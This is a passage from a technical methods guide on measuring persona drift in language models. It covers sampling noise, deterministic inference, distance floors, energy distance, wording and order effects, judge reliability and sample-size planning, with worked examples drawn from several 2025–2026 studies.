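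Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that the batch size no longer affects the order of the additions, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that runs open models. Over 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. In one normal-mode test, the number of distinct outputs rose from 5 to 18 as the shared opening text grew longer, then fell to 2 for the longest text. This is another reason to measure the variation at the checkpoint itself.

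In a persona study, this affects long open answers more than one-token ratings. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of graphics processor and found that they varied negligibly between runs when they were close to 0 or 1, but significantly when they were between 0.2 and 0.8. A one-token rating at temperature 0 will therefore usually stay the same between runs, unless two options are nearly tied. A long open answer contains many points where the likeliest tokens are nearly tied, and one changed word early on can alter everything after it.

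*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much outputs vary across identical repeats. The variation termed "drift" in its title is noise in the sense used here. At temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. If this share is the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of runs, a model that gave the same output in all of 20 runs would still score 0.05, so the figure for Llama may be close to the minimum. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

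Counting distinct texts also exaggerates the noise in a persona score. Two replies that give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" count as different, but a judge would probably rate them the same for character. The researcher should therefore score the repeats the same way as the real answers and calculate the spread from the scores.

A deterministic mode is still useful for anyone who runs an open model, because it guarantees that any difference between two answers comes from a difference in the text before them. But a different answer is not enough to show that the conversation changed the persona, since even an added space can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

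### Reading the probabilities directly

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. For a rating from 1 to 5, the researcher can then calculate the average answer without sampling any answers. If the model gives the ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.20, 0.64 and 0.16, the average is 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.16 = 3.96, and the standard deviation is 0.60. Estimating that average by sampling, with a standard error of 0.02, would take about 900 answers.

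Interfaces usually report the probabilities for temperature 1. Raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the probabilities at temperature T. At temperature 0.7, the three probabilities become about 0.14, 0.75 and 0.10, and the standard deviation falls from 0.60 to 0.50. A study that measured its noise at 0.7 and its drift at 1 would underestimate the noise by about a sixth.

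This method works only when the whole answer is one token, and an interface that lists only a few tokens may leave out some of the ratings. The model may also begin with a word such as "I" instead of a number. The researcher should add up the probabilities of the five ratings and report how far the total falls below 1, because a growing tendency to refuse the question would otherwise go unnoticed. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities apply only to that reasoning, and another run may reach a different rating. Open-ended answers that a judge has to score still require sampling.

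The reported probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, as Chauvin and colleagues found when they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks. The researcher should therefore take several readings at each checkpoint.

### Distances that never reach zero

Many drift studies report how far an answer has moved but not in which direction. Noise averages out of a signed change, but it keeps the average distance above zero even when there is no drift. In the running example without drift, the 20-question mean is as likely to rise as to fall, and its average change over many conversations is zero. The average *size* of the change is 0.19 × √(2/π), or 0.15. Adding conversations makes this figure more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

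The floor is higher if the researcher calculates the size of the change on each question and then averages over the 20 questions, instead of averaging the answers first. Two answers drawn from the probabilities 0.20, 0.64 and 0.16 differ by 0.59 points on average, so the researcher will find a "drift" of about 0.59 in a model that has not changed, four times the floor for the same data averaged first.

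*SPASM* measures drift with a distance of this kind. Before each turn, Luo and Laban put their questions to the simulated person in a separate call that contains the system prompt and the conversation so far, at temperature 0. The list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning is called an *embedding*. With the answer from before the conversation as the first answer, the drift at turn t is

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(answer at turn t))

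Here E is the embedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The score ranges from 0, when they point in the same direction, to 2. The formula does not subtract ordinary variation between answers. Temperature 0 keeps the score from this variation low, but the Feynman replies show that it can still be above 0 for open answers.

This weakness has little effect on the paper's main result, which compares two ways of presenting the dialogue history to the simulated person. Luo and Laban ran 50 personas through three conversations each. Drift scores were 0.006 to 0.042 lower, depending on the model and the question, when the history marked which turns were the person's own and which were the partner's, although the smallest reduction was not statistically significant. The floor is part of both scores, so it cancels when they are subtracted, provided that ordinary variation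 is the same with both kinds of history.

The floor does affect estimates of how much drift the new history prevents. If the average score with the usual history were 0.20, a reduction of 0.042 would be 21% of the score. But if two answers with no conversation between them already differed by 0.10, only 0.10 of the score would be drift, and the same reduction would remove 42% of the drift. Luo and Laban also add up the scores over a conversation by taking the area under the curve. This total includes the floor at every turn, so it grows with the length of the conversation even if the persona doesn't change.

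Luo and Laban also embedded everything the simulated person said in a conversation and compared conversations that shared a persona, which gives a rough idea of the size of such floors. The average distance was between 0.08 and 0.34, depending on which two models were talking. These figures come from whole conversations at temperature 0.7, so they do not apply to the probe answers, but they suggest that no single floor will work for all models. A simple, direct way to measure the floor for the probe answers is to ask the three questions twice before the conversation begins and calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.

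### Removing the floor

Subtracting the floor from the measured distance removes too much. In the running example, the real changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 across conversations. Suppose they average zero. Noise and real change together then have a standard deviation of √(0.036 + 0.04), or 0.28, and the average size of the measured change is 0.22. Subtracting the floor of 0.15 leaves 0.07, although the real changes have an average size of 0.16. Subtraction works better on squared changes because variances add. The average squared change is 0.076, and subtracting the noise variance of 0.036 leaves 0.04, the square of the true standard deviation of 0.2.

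*Energy distance* is a more general correction that works for ratings and embeddings alike. The researcher collects several early and several late answers to the same question and calculates

energy distance = 2 × D(early, late) − D(early, early) − D(late, late)

where D is the average distance between two answers, one from each of the groups in brackets. If nothing has changed, an early and a late answer are on average as far apart as two early ones or two late ones, and the expected result is zero.

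For ratings, the distance is the difference in points. Suppose the early probabilities of "3", "4" and "5" are 0.20, 0.64 and 0.16, as before, and the late ones are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The average rating has fallen from 3.96 to 3.70.

| Pairs of answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Early and early | 0.589 |
| Late and late | 0.660 |
| Early and late | 0.668 |

The energy distance is 2 × 0.668 − 0.589 − 0.660, or 0.087. A researcher who looked only at the distance between early and late answers would report 0.67, most of which would be present even if nothing had changed.

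Two mistakes in the calculation can make the average energy distance positive even when the model has not changed. The first is to include the distance from an answer to itself, which is always zero, in the averages within a group. With five answers in each group, this would give an average energy distance of 0.24 for an unchanged model, more than the real effect in the table. The second is to replace negative estimates with zero. Some estimates will fall below zero by chance, and the researcher should keep them so that they offset the positive ones.

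The choice of distance determines which changes the measure can detect. *SPASM*'s cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance between two embeddings scaled to length one. With a squared distance, the energy formula reduces to the squared distance between the two groups' averages. This removes the noise but misses any change that leaves the average the same. For example, a model might always answer "4" early on and later answer "3" half the time and "5" the other half. The energy distance between the early and late answers is zero with squared differences but 1 with plain differences. For embeddings, the square root of twice the cosine distance gives the plain straight-line distance. With that distance, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

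Energy distance needs at least two answers to each question at both points, but the running example has only one. Collecting a second answer to each question at every checkpoint would double the total from 3,600 answers to 7,200. Collecting it only at the start and the last checkpoint would add 1,200.

### What repeated questionnaires have found

Psychologists were giving models the same questionnaire repeatedly before persona drift became a separate topic. Lin's review describes two early studies. Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a personality questionnaire every two weeks for about four months, and the scores stayed stable even though the model version changed once. Bodroža and colleagues (2024) found that stability over time varied considerably between models, questionnaires and traits. A broader survey, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), also describes the findings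 on reliability as mixed and dependent on the trait, test format, prompt and model.

In a larger test, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, had four models each take seven questionnaires 100 times in independent runs. The questionnaires were the BFI-2, which measures five broad traits, the MBTI, which sorts people into types, and five reworded versions of the two. Each BFI-2 trait score is the sum of 12 ratings from 1 to 5. If those ratings vary independently, dividing the score's variance by 12 and taking the square root gives a rough standard deviation for a single rating.

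| Model | Variance of trait scores, average of five traits | Implied standard deviation of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3/R1 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 6.4 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 0.90 |

The 0.6 in the running example falls within this range. These models are old, and newer ones may vary more or less. If a model gave its answers in one conversation, they are probably not fully independent. Wang and colleagues also fixed the random seeds, which should have reduced the variation. The table therefore cannot replace a study's own repeats.

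Wang and colleagues conclude that the personality traits of larger models are more stable. Part of this pattern probably arises because scores near the end of the scale have little room to vary. DeepSeek's average score for agreeableness was 57.9 out of a possible 60, and the variance was only 1.7. On extraversion, where its average was 46.4, the variance was 5.9. GPT-4o's average for extraversion was 40.3, near the middle of the scale, and its variance was 5.1, the same as that of the much smaller ChatGLM3-6B. Llama 3.1 8B still varied more on that trait, with a variance of 10.6. Drift studies face the same difficulty, since a probe that almost always gets the top rating has little noise but also little room to show an increase.

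ChatGLM3-6B often refused to answer items on two of the reworded questionnaires, and Wang and colleagues attribute some of its higher variances to these refusals. A refusal counted as missing or zero in a total score can look like a large swing in personality, so a persona study should count refusals separately.

The study also reports that models are far less stable than people, but its figures do not establish this because it used different measures for the two. For the 60 human participants, Wang and colleagues calculated correlations between two sittings two weeks apart, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, while for the models they calculated variances. A correlation measures how consistently people's scores keep their positions relative to one another. It can be high even when each person's score moves by several points, if scores differ enough between people. The noise variance in a human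 score is (1 − r) times the total variance, where r is the correlation. For extraversion, r was 0.889. If we assume that people's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the noise variance would be 0.111 × 64, or 7.1, which is more than GPT-4o's 5.1 and less than Llama's 10.6.

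## Variation from wording, question order and scoring

Repeating a question with the same wording, position and scorer measures only sampling noise. It misses the variation introduced when a study paraphrases its probes, changes their order or uses a judge whose scoring standards change.

### Writing and checking wording variants

A wording variant is a paraphrase of a probe meant to ask the same thing. Psychologists call the agreement between such versions *parallel-forms reliability*. Lin requires both this and test-retest reliability before a study describes a model in psychological terms.

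Lin cites two examples of small edits with large effects. Models' moral judgements changed dramatically when researchers relabelled "Case 1" as "(A)". In a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. Unlike the first edit, which keeps the meaning the same, the second changes the facts of the story, so the result is a different question rather than a paraphrase.

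A variant of a rating question should keep the subject, the strength of the claim, its direction and the answer scale. "I usually prefer to work alone" could become "Working by myself generally suits me better", but not "I dislike other people", which is a different claim, or "I usually prefer to work with others", which is the opposite claim. Reversing the score does not make opposite statements equivalent, since models have agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", as Lin notes. Reversed statements are still useful as separate questions, because if a model becomes more inclined to agree with any statement during a conversation, its ratings of ordinary and reversed statements will rise together.

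Lin recommends expert review and a pilot test. Reviewers who do not know which version is the original can mark any that seem to ask something else. The pilot then measures how much the remaining variants differ. Suppose the researcher asks ten variants of one question 20 times each in fresh contexts. Sampling noise gives each variant's average a standard error of 0.6/√20, or 0.13. If the ten averages have a standard deviation of 0.33, the part due to wording is √(0.33² − 0.13²), or about 0.3, the figure in the running example. Ten variants give only a rough estimate, so pooling the variances of all 20 questions is better.

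Researchers should reread a wording variant that has an unusual average, but drop it only if its meaning differs. Dropping every unusual variant would keep only those that agree, making the effect of wording look smaller than it is.

### When to keep the wording fixed

If a question has the same wording early and late, any constant effect of the wording cancels in the difference. In the running example, the change in the 20-question mean then has a standard error of 0.190. If the researcher draws a new wording for every answer, the variance of each answer rises from 0.36 to 0.45, and the standard error rises to √(2 × 0.45/20), or 0.212. A change in one conversation then has to be at least 0.42 points to be significant, instead of 0.37.

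The problem is worse if the researcher rewrites the 20 questions once for the late checkpoint and uses the new version in all 30 conversations. Every conversation then has the same wording error, so averaging over conversations does not reduce it. The error has a standard deviation of √(0.18/20), or 0.095 points, compared with 0.050 for all other variation in the average change over 30 conversations. A researcher who ignored this error would find a significant average change in about 36% of studies with no real change, instead of the intended 5%.

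Results obtained with fixed wording may also hold only for that wording. *Stable Personas* gave models the same ADHD personas through three prompts that were meant to be equivalent. With the moderate persona, the judges' ratings fell by 1.3 points over the conversation when the prompt described the symptoms as numbers on a scale, and by 3.3 when it used paraphrased text. These were persona prompts, not probes, but they show that wording can affect the amount of drift as well as the level of the scores, and keeping the wording fixed does not cancel an effect on drift.

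A good compromise is to choose a random wording for each question in each conversation and keep it for all checkpoints in that conversation. Wording effects that stay constant across checkpoints then cancel in comparisons within a conversation, and the average over conversations covers many wordings.

Identical wording also makes it easy for a model to copy an earlier answer that is still in its context. Suppose the model repeats its earlier rating half the time and otherwise draws a new one. A real fall of 0.30 will then appear as a fall of 0.15, and the noise in the difference will shrink from 0.19 to 0.13. Both effects make the model look steadier than it is. Paraphrasing may reduce the copying, but asking each probe in a separate copy of the conversation, which is then discarded, prevents it and allows the wording to stay fixed.

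### What PERSIST measured

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) studied these effects in more than two million answers, using a test framework called PERSIST. The answers came from two questionnaires written for people. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about five broad traits, and the Short Dark Triad has 27 about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5 and had to reply with a single digit.

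In the main experiment, Tosato and colleagues asked each model the questions one at a time in a single conversation, so the model's earlier answers stayed in its context. They did this for 250 random question orders per model. They set the temperature to 0, so almost all the variation in the answers to each question came from the order.

The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 lists 29 models. Two are Claude models of unknown size, and the others have between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Six of the 29 were used only in reasoning tests. Larger models varied less, but Tosato and colleagues report standard deviations of more than 0.3 points even for models above 400 billion parameters. The first version put this figure above 0.4 and reported that reordering shifted scores by an average of 20% of the scale, which would be 0.8 points.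 The published version omits the 20% figure, so 0.3 is safer to use.

An order effect of 0.3 points is as large as the wording effect in the running example. How much it changes a 20-question mean depends on whether a given order shifts the answers in the same direction. If each answer shifts independently, the mean varies by 0.3/√20, or about 0.07. If one early answer shifts all the others the same way, the mean could vary by as much as 0.3, and adding questions would not reduce this variation. Asking each question in its own copy of the conversation removes the order effect.

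To study wording, Tosato and colleagues had a language model write 100 versions of each statement, which two of the researchers checked and improved. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, answers varied more when the statements were reworded than when they were reordered. The 19 smaller models showed no significant difference.

They also asked the reworded questions with and without the earlier questions and answers in the context. Keeping this history made the smaller models' answers much more variable and the larger models' answers less variable. The larger models may have been matching their new ratings to the earlier ones, though the experiment did not test this. If so, a large model will look more stable when it answers the probes in one conversation than when it answers each probe separately.

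The reported p-value, below 0.001, makes the result for larger models look more certain than it is. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with only four data points, one per model. The calculation must have treated individual questions as the data, as the first version did with 284 of them. Asking four models many questions provides good evidence about those four, but little about large models in general.

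In the published tests, which ran at temperature 0.6, written reasoning made answers vary more between runs. Yet with reasoning, most models for which token probabilities were available assigned a higher probability to the rating they gave. Each run produced a different justification, which then made one rating highly likely.

The assigned persona also affected the variation. Answers varied less when a model played a Buddhist monk than when it answered as an assistant, and more when it played a person with schizophrenia. Researchers should therefore measure the noise with the persona prompt in place. Rewriting the statements to suit language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference in the published version.

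Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their data cannot settle this, partly because no human comparison group answered the questions in 250 different orders. The study's human norms describe how people differ from one another, so they don't show how much one person's answers would change. For drift research, the results matter mainly because reordering or rewording questions can change a single rating as much as a modest drift would.

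### Splitting the variance into components

Researchers can divide the variance of a score into *variance components*, one for each source. For an answer that a judge rates, a simple model is

score = overall mean + conversation + question + wording + repeat + judge

Each term after the mean is a deviation with its own variance. If the deviations are independent, the total variance is the sum of their five variances. Averaging over more items of one kind reduces only the variance from deviations that differ between those items.

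The table applies this to the average change between the start and one later checkpoint in the running example, with 20 questions in each of 30 conversations.

| Source of variation | Variance in one change | Averaged over | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (real changes differ) | 0.04 | 30 conversations | 0.0013 |
| Repeat (sampling noise, early and late) | 0.72 | 600 pairs of answers | 0.0012 |
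| Wording, drawn anew for every answer | 0.18 | 600 pairs of answers | 0.0003 |
| Wording, one new version for all conversations | 0.18 | 20 questions | 0.0090 |

Asking every question 100 times in each conversation would nearly eliminate the 0.0012 but leave the 0.0013 unchanged. The last two rows start from the same variance, but one ends up with 30 times as much error because its conversations share their wordings.

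The running example has no figures for the other two components. Differences in the questions' average scores cancel when the same questions appear early and late, but some questions still drift more than others. This variation matters only if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the 20 questions, and only more questions can reduce it. A judge's constant leniency cancels in the same way. If a judge is lenient toward one kind of text and strict toward another, having that judge rate more answers does not remove the error, and only more judges can average it out.

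*Stable Personas* estimated several components from real data. Seven models played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or answered without a persona. In the first experiment, the models described a typical workday and filled in a questionnaire about themselves in 3,473 separate conversations. Three judge models rated the descriptions without seeing the persona prompts. In the second experiment, the models had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner, and the researchers collected questionnaire scores and judge ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18. All scores ran from 0 to 36.

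| Source | Separate conversations, self-report | Separate conversations, judges | Long conversations, self-report | Long conversations, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Wording of the persona prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Conversation | – | – | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Turn | – | – | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Unexplained | 6.8% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 6.9% |

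The persona's share of the variation is large partly because the researchers chose very different personas. In the separate conversations, average self-reports ranged from 1.2 for the low-intensity persona to 29.0 for the high-intensity one. Since the shares add up to 100%, such a wide gap reduces every other source's share.

For example, turn explained only 1.3% of the variance, although the judges' ratings of the high-intensity persona fell by 3.5 points, a fifth of their starting level. The analysis used a single turn effect for all personas, and because the low-intensity and default ratings hardly moved, the average over all conversations fell only from about 9.4 to 7.7. That fall adds little to a total variance of roughly 55, most of which comes from differences between personas. A drift study should therefore report the change in points as well as its share of the variance.

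The small share of variation attributed to prompt wording is misleading for a similar reason. In the separate conversations, the moderate persona's average self-report was 15.1 with the numerical prompt and 21.1 with the ordinary text prompt. For the high-intensity persona, the numerical prompt gave the higher score, 30.1 against 28.2. A single wording effect for all personas cannot represent these opposite effects, so much of this variation is counted as unexplained.

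The table has no row for judges because the analysis used the average of the three ratings. To estimate the variation between judges, a researcher has to keep each judge's ratings separate.

### The judge as a second instrument

A judge is a measuring instrument with its own noise and bias, so it needs testing just as the probes do. Researchers often report the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the texts:

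ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance from judge error)

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, four language models each rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. They saw only the latest four turns and did not see the persona prompt. The ICC was 0.899 for a single judge and 0.973 for the average of all four. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the second figure from the first. For k judges and a single-judge ICC of R,

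ICC of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R) = (4 × 0.899) / (1 + 3 × 0.899) = 0.973

Judge error makes up 0.101 of the variance in a single judge's ratings, and averaging four judges' ratings divides that error variance by four. The 0.973 therefore follows from the 0.899 and isn't separate evidence that the judges are reliable.

The ICC also depends on how much the texts differ. Suppose a judge's error has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the true scores of the texts have a standard deviation of 9, the ICC is 81/(81 + 9), or 0.90. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 4, the ICC falls to 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. The simulated students' ratings fell steeply, so early and late texts differed greatly. The ICC's narrow confidence interval (0.896 to 0.903) suggests that the calculation covered all 8,400 rated checkpoints. If so, the real decline would have raised the ICC. The same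 judges might look much less reliable in a study of a stable persona, where the researcher needs to detect small changes.

Versions of ICC differ in how they treat constant differences between judges. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* used ICC(3,1), which ignores them, so two judges can get a perfect ICC even if one always scores 2 points higher. This suits a study of change in which the same judges rate every checkpoint. *Stable Personas* used ICC(2,1), which counts such differences as error and is the better choice when the absolute scores matter or a judge may be replaced.

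In the long conversations of *Stable Personas*, this figure fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Part of the fall probably came from the personas' ratings moving closer together. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that this alone would have lowered the ICC to about 0.77, so the judges probably also disagreed more. At each checkpoint they rated all the turns so far, and the paper acknowledges that they may have applied different standards to longer texts. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* avoided this problem by having a segment of fixed length rated at each checkpoint.

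High agreement does not rule out a bias that all the judges share. If every judge mistakes short replies for a weaker persona, their shared mistake will raise the ICC just as a real difference between the texts would. *Stable Personas* checked for this by having five psychologists rate 20 of the workday descriptions. The ICC between their average ratings and those of the judge models was 0.95, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.99. This is evidence that the judge models can tell strong personas from weak ones. But the 20 texts came from separate conversations and included every persona, so the check provides little evidence about whether the models can detect small changes late in a conversation.

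### When judges disagree about the drift

Agreement between judges on individual answers is also a poor guide to whether they agree on drift. Ding and colleagues had five judge models from different families rate Claude Sonnet 5's answers after real coding sessions and after filler. The average difference between the two conditions ranged from +0.166 with the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to −0.116 with a GPT judge, so these two judges disagreed about whether real sessions made the model more or less like the Assistant.

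A constant difference in leniency between the judges cannot explain this, because it would cancel when Ding and colleagues subtracted one condition from the other. The judges must have responded differently to the kinds of answers the two conditions produced. Averaging the Sonnet and GPT ratings gave a gap of +0.025 (interval −0.010 to +0.060), which is indistinguishable from zero.

The average gap across all five judges was +0.037, and its interval, from +0.011 to +0.064, excluded zero, but this interval reflects only the variation between sessions. A range of 0.28 among five judges suggests a standard deviation of about 0.12. If we treat the five as a sample of possible judges, the average is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction, so the average gap from another panel could easily have been zero or negative.

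Comparisons between models were more consistent across judges. Every judge found larger gaps for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The audit supports the claim that some models shift more than others, but gives little support to any exact figure for Sonnet 5.

In a separate audit, Ding and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5 on 190 answers from 19 models. The judges gave the same score 61.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.42:

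kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.42 implies that chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement. This kappa indicates only moderate agreement, yet both judges' scores gave the same average gap of +0.32. Neither kappa nor the ICC measures how much the choice of judge affects the result, so researchers should calculate the drift separately for each judge and report the range.

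Adding more judges cannot make up for having too few answers. In the same audit, with five answers per condition, the gap for Haiku 4.5 was +0.80 with one judge and −0.20 with the other. With 125 answers per condition, the gaps were +0.90 and +0.82. Ding and colleagues attribute the judges' earlier disagreement to sampling, made worse by cut-off output from the GPT-5 judge.

For DeepSeek V3, both judges found a gap of −1.00 from five answers, but with 125 answers the gaps were +0.44 and +0.54. The judges had agreed on the wrong direction because both had rated the same unrepresentative answers, and the provider's occasional empty replies had added to the error.

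Ding and colleagues also measured each answer without a judge, by counting features such as hedging phrases, expressions of preference, paragraph breaks and length. In the representative session, the main pattern in these counts matched the judge's scores. Such counts can miss a change of meaning, but they give the same result every time and do not share a language model's biases.

### Re-scoring old answers

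The simplest protection against a judge that changes during a study is to save all the answers and have one version of the judge rate them at the end, in random order and without labels showing which came early or late.

When monitoring runs too long to leave all the scoring until the end, the researcher can save a fixed set of old answers and have the judge rate them again with each new batch. Because the answers are the same, any systematic change in their scores must come from the judge or its instructions. Suppose the judge's repeated ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the set contains 200 answers. The change in their average score between two rounds of rating then has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/200), or 0.04, so a shift of more than 0.08 is unlikely to be noise. Automated alarms can use the same comparison.

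The set should cover the whole scale and include answers from early and late in conversations. For example, a judge might become stricter only toward answers without hedges, and a set of mostly hedged answers would barely show the change. The researcher can subtract the average shift from all the new scores only if high and low scores moved by the same amount. Otherwise, the researcher should rate all the answers again with the new judge.

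Ding and colleagues collected most of their larger set of answers in July 2026 and added answers from three newer models in September, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge both times. The judge may have changed between those dates even though its name did not, so re-scoring some of the July answers in September would be a sensible check on comparisons between the two groups. Ding and colleagues are releasing the individual answers and scores, so other researchers could test new judges on the old answers.

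Saved answers can also be re-scored after a provider withdraws a model, because re-scoring requires only the stored text. By the time Ding and colleagues re-examined DeepSeek V3, the original provider had retired its version, so they had to generate new answers through another company.

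## Deciding what change matters and how much data it takes

The *smallest change that matters* is the size below which a researcher will treat drift as unimportant. It depends on what people use the model for, so the researcher can't work it out by measuring the noise, and collecting more data doesn't alter it. The smallest change a study can detect does depend on the noise, and it shrinks as the study collects more data. If it is larger than the smallest change that matters, the study will miss drift that people care about. A very large study will find statistically significant changes that nobody would notice.

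The researcher has to choose the smallest change that matters before seeing the results. Someone who already knows that the average fell by 0.20 can make the fall count as important by setting the threshold at 0.15, or as unimportant by setting it at 0.25.

### Choosing the number

The best way to decide what change matters is to consider what the score means. In the running example, the 20-question mean falls by 0.25 when five answers drop by one point. Suppose the researcher decides that users would notice a change of this size but not a smaller one.

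Another way to set the limit is to compare it with a difference that everyone agrees is large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its limit at 5 percentage points for eight models with similar scores, because a gap of 30 to 48 points separated them from another group. It also reported results for limits of 3 and 7 points. For a persona assigned by a prompt, the obvious yardstick is the difference between the model's scores with and without that prompt. If the model averages 4.2 with the prompt and 3.2 without it, a fall of 0.25 takes it a quarter of the way back to its default.

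Some researchers set the smallest change that matters as a fraction of the standard deviation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) cites a common rule of half a standard deviation, which gave 0.44 on its five-point scale, but uses a stricter 0.25. For single answers in the running example, 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.30. Neither threshold is based on what users notice, and both grow with the noise, so a less careful measurement would make drift easier to dismiss.

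Ding and colleagues use a threshold of 0.30, a tenth of their scale's range, and their paper gives no derivation for it. They count 17 of 23 models as drifting, but would have counted 20 with a threshold of 0.25 and 15 with 0.35. They also apply the same threshold to results with very different amounts of noise. The 23 gaps mostly average 60 pairs of answers each, but in a separate study of early checkpoints each gap compares 25 answers with 25 others. At the noise level of Claude Haiku 4.5 in that study, a model with no true gap would cross the threshold in one direction or the other about 22% of the time. The intervals reported with the gaps are therefore better evidence than whether a gap crosses the threshold.

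### The noise band for one conversation

For a single conversation, the researcher compares the 20-question mean at the start with the mean at a later checkpoint. With K answers to each question at both points, 95% of the differences that arise without drift lie within

± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6² / (20K))

This gives a noise band of ±0.37 with one answer per question and ±0.17 with five, so a change of 0.25 would be detectable with five answers but not with one. Halving the band takes four times as many answers.

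Clinical psychologists use the same calculation to judge whether a patient has changed during treatment. It is the *reliable change index* of Jacobson and Truax, which *Specialized inpatient treatment of adult anorexia nervosa* writes as

RCI = (score before − score after) / S_diff, where S_diff = √(2 × SE²) and SE = s × √(1 − r)

Here s is the standard deviation of the patients' scores before treatment and r is the reliability of the questionnaire. A change counts as reliable if the index exceeds 1.96. In the running example S_diff is 0.19, so the fall from 3.90 to 3.60 has an index of 1.58 and is not reliable. A reliable change would have to exceed 1.96 × 0.19 = 0.37, the same threshold as before.

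Clinicians calculate the standard error from r, rather than measuring the noise directly, because patients remember their earlier answers. Like the ICC, r depends on how much the scores in a group differ, so r and s have to come from similar groups. Suppose the starting means in a study with varied system prompts have a standard deviation of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.80. The formula gives the correct standard error of 0.134. If a second researcher uses the same 0.80 for more uniform conversations with a standard deviation of 0.15, the band is ±0.19, half its proper width. Researchers who study language models can avoid this error by measuring the noise directly.

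A threshold of 1.96 limits false positives to 5% of the patients who have not changed. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, describes a change beyond 1.96 as 95% likely not to come from measurement error, but the threshold does not guarantee that. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations drift so far that the test catches all of them. The other 900 will produce about 45 false positives, so nearly a third of the 145 flagged conversations will not have drifted.

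A reliable change may still be too small to matter. With 100 answers per question, the noise band narrows to ±0.04, so a persona that moved by 0.05 would probably count as changed. Jacobson and Truax addressed this with a second condition. *Validity of clinically significant change classifications yielded by Jacobson-Truax and Hageman-Arrindell methods* explains that patients count as recovered only if they have changed reliably and their new score is in the healthy range. Those who change reliably but remain outside that range count as improved. A persona study can likewise require a change to exceed both the noise band and the smallest change that matters.

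### The average over many conversations

Claims about a model usually concern its average over many conversations. *Power* is the chance that a study will detect a real change of a given size, and researchers commonly plan for 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can detect between two models answering the same questions. If conversations take the place of his questions, and early and late answers take the place of the two models, it becomes

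smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((0.2² + 2 × 0.6²/(20K)) / N)

where N is the number of conversations. The square root is the standard error of the average change. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the real change has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out for 80% of estimates to pass that point. With 30 conversations and one answer per question, the variance for each conversation is 0.04 + 0.036 = 0.076, the standard error is √(0.076/30), or 0.050, and the smallest detectable change is 0.141.

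| Conversations | Answers per question at each point | Answers needed for one comparison | Smallest change detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.141 |
| 30 | 5 | 6,000 | 0.111 |
| 30 | Unlimited | – | 0.102 |
| 60 | 1 | 2,400 | 0.100 |

Sixty conversations with one answer per question do slightly better than 30 conversations with any number of answers per question, because repeating the questions reduces only the 0.036 from sampling noise, not the 0.04 from real differences between conversations.

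These figures assume that each question has the same wording early and late. If the researcher rewrites the questions once for all the late checkpoints, the smallest detectable change with 30 conversations and one answer rises from 0.141 to 0.30. The figures also treat the standard deviations as known. Estimating them from the same 30 conversations raises 0.141 to about 0.146. If the smallest change that matters is 0.25, about 12 conversations would be enough.

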